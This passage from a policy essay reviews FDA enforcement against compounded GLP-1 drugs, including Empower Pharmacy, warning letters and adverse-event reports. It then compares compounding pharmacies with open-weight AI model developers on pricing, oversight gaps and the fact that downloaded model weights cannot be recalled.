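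The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Pharmacies had until 22 April to stop copying semaglutide, and outsourcing facilities until 22 May, according to the seller FormBlends. Many compounders continued on other legal grounds. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, estimated that 1 million people took a compounded GLP-1 drug in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*.

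Online clinics made this scale possible. Semuels (2026), in *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?*, describes a 72-year-old woman whose doctor had declined to prescribe a GLP-1 drug. A telehealth site gave her a prescription after a brief questionnaire, and a compounding pharmacy sent her tirzepatide for $250 a month, compared with $399 from the manufacturer, Eli Lilly. The requirement that each patient have a prescription had kept compounding small mainly because prescriptions took a doctor's time, and telehealth has made them much quicker to get.

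In September 2026 the FDA warned Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston, that it was illegally making copies in "inordinate amounts", as CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports. Empower had added ingredients such as vitamin B12 to the drugs. A pharmacy may sell an altered version if the prescriber decides the change makes a significant difference for that patient. According to *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), the FDA found the same justification repeated across large numbers of prescriptions and called the claimed differences a pretext. It also objected to telehealth sites whose preset menus could steer doctors towards a ready-made product.

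The FDA also criticised Empower's sterility checks. In one check, staff fill containers with nutrient broth to see whether anything grows, but Empower hadn't done this under the hardest conditions of real production. The letter came ten months after the inspection ended.

Empower also has two registered outsourcing facilities. Now that the shortage is over, those facilities can't copy the drugs, but its pharmacy, which is subject to weaker manufacturing rules, can still sell altered versions to individual patients.

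### Enforcement and harm

The FDA did little publicly about the copies until September 2025, when it sent more than 40 warning letters to telehealth-based sellers, according to McDermott's *FDA puts compounded weight loss drug advertising in its crosshairs*. It sent another 30 in February 2026, as Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports, and 25 in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). The letters mostly concerned advertising, especially claims that made compounded drugs sound FDA-approved. The FDA also has a "green list" meant to keep out ingredients from unverified foreign sources.

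Inspection has had some effect on registered facilities. The FDA found problems, including vermin, at MedisourceRx, owned by the telehealth company Hims & Hers, according to BioSpace's *Hims & Hers’ Woes Compound as FDA Hits Company With Warning Letter*. The FDA's list dates the inspection to June 2025 and the warning letter to December. The FDA closed the matter in July 2026, 13 months after the inspection.

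By July 2025 the FDA had received 605 reports of adverse events involving compounded semaglutide and 545 involving compounded tirzepatide. A report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm, but the totals may be far too low because ordinary pharmacies don't have to report such events. Some patients had injected five to 20 times the intended dose. Many compounded drugs come in vials from which patients measure their own doses, and in August 2026 the FDA wrote to the association of state pharmacy boards about how compounders label these drugs (FDA, 2026). The known harm is still much less severe than in 2012.

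### Who gains from calling the copies unsafe

Novo Nordisk has questioned the quality of compounded drugs while telling investors that they are a barrier to its growth. Lilly has sued Empower. Both companies would sell more if the copies disappeared, which is a good reason to check their safety claims against other evidence. The FDA also sent each company a warning letter about its own promotion in September 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Sends Warning Letters to More Than 50 GLP-1 Compounders and Manufacturers*.

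FDA inspectors don't share the manufacturers' commercial interest, and they have found faults. Besides the 2026 letter to its pharmacy, Empower received a warning letter in April 2025 about production problems at its Houston outsourcing facility (Fierce Pharma, *Texas outsourcer in Lilly's compounded tirzepatide lawsuit hit with FDA warning letter*). This supports the manufacturers' general warning, though it doesn't show that most copies are dangerous.

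The benefits are easier to measure. At the prices Semuels gives, a patient saves $149 a month, or $1,788 a year. During the shortage, some patients may have had no other source. Supporters quoted in Pifer Parduhn's *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (2026) also argue that compounding helps people who need versions tailored to them. Manufacturers' prices have since come down, perhaps partly because of competition from the copies. Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies* discusses a compounded version of Novo's Wegovy pill that Hims & Hers priced at $49 a month. It might have pushed manufacturers' prices lower still, but the company withdrew it under legal threats.

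### How far the comparison with open-weight models holds

Like drug compounders, open-weight developers offer cheap alternatives to expensive products, but at much larger discounts. Lilly charges about 1.6 times the compounded price for tirzepatide, whereas OpenAI charges about 36 times as much per input token for GPT-5.5 as DeepSeek does for V4 Flash.

Responsibility for oversight is unclear in both industries. Massachusetts licensed NECC, but most of the people it harmed lived in other states, and state and federal officials could each leave the problem to the other. Chinese and Western regulators can likewise each leave Moonshot's Kimi K3 to the other.

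Buyers in either market don't provide much of a check on producers. Patients want sterile drugs but can't test for sterility. FDA (2026) advises them to look out for spelling mistakes on labels and prices that seem too good to be true, but a competent but careless pharmacy could easily avoid both. Patients can also sue after the fact, and *Empower Pharmacy class action alleges company falsely marketed compounded GLP-1 drugs* (Richards, 2026) describes one such suit. A business choosing an AI model can test it thoroughly, but like the travel agency in Tsoy's model, it will mostly care about errors that cost it money. Attackers may choose a model because its safeguards are weak.

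The comparison fails once something has gone wrong, because nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded. NECC, by contrast, recalled the contaminated lots, and clinics could throw away any vials they hadn't used.

A compounding pharmacy uses an active ingredient that a manufacturer has already tested in clinical trials, so the main dangers are contamination and wrong doses. Most open-weight developers, by contrast, train their own models. Moonshot trained K3 itself, so tests of other companies' models can't show what K3 can do. The closest equivalent to a compounding pharmacy is a firm that adapts someone else's weights, such as the start-up serving tax lawyers. Open-weight developers also have no approval system to avoid, because none of the American or European laws requires even a frontier lab to get approval for each model.

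A voluntary tier would be harder to create in AI. Congress could offer compounders the right to sell in bulk without prescriptions, and those that supplied hospitals wanted this enough to accept inspections. An open-weight developer can already distribute its model to anyone, so a government would have to offer something else in return for testing, such as access to public contracts.
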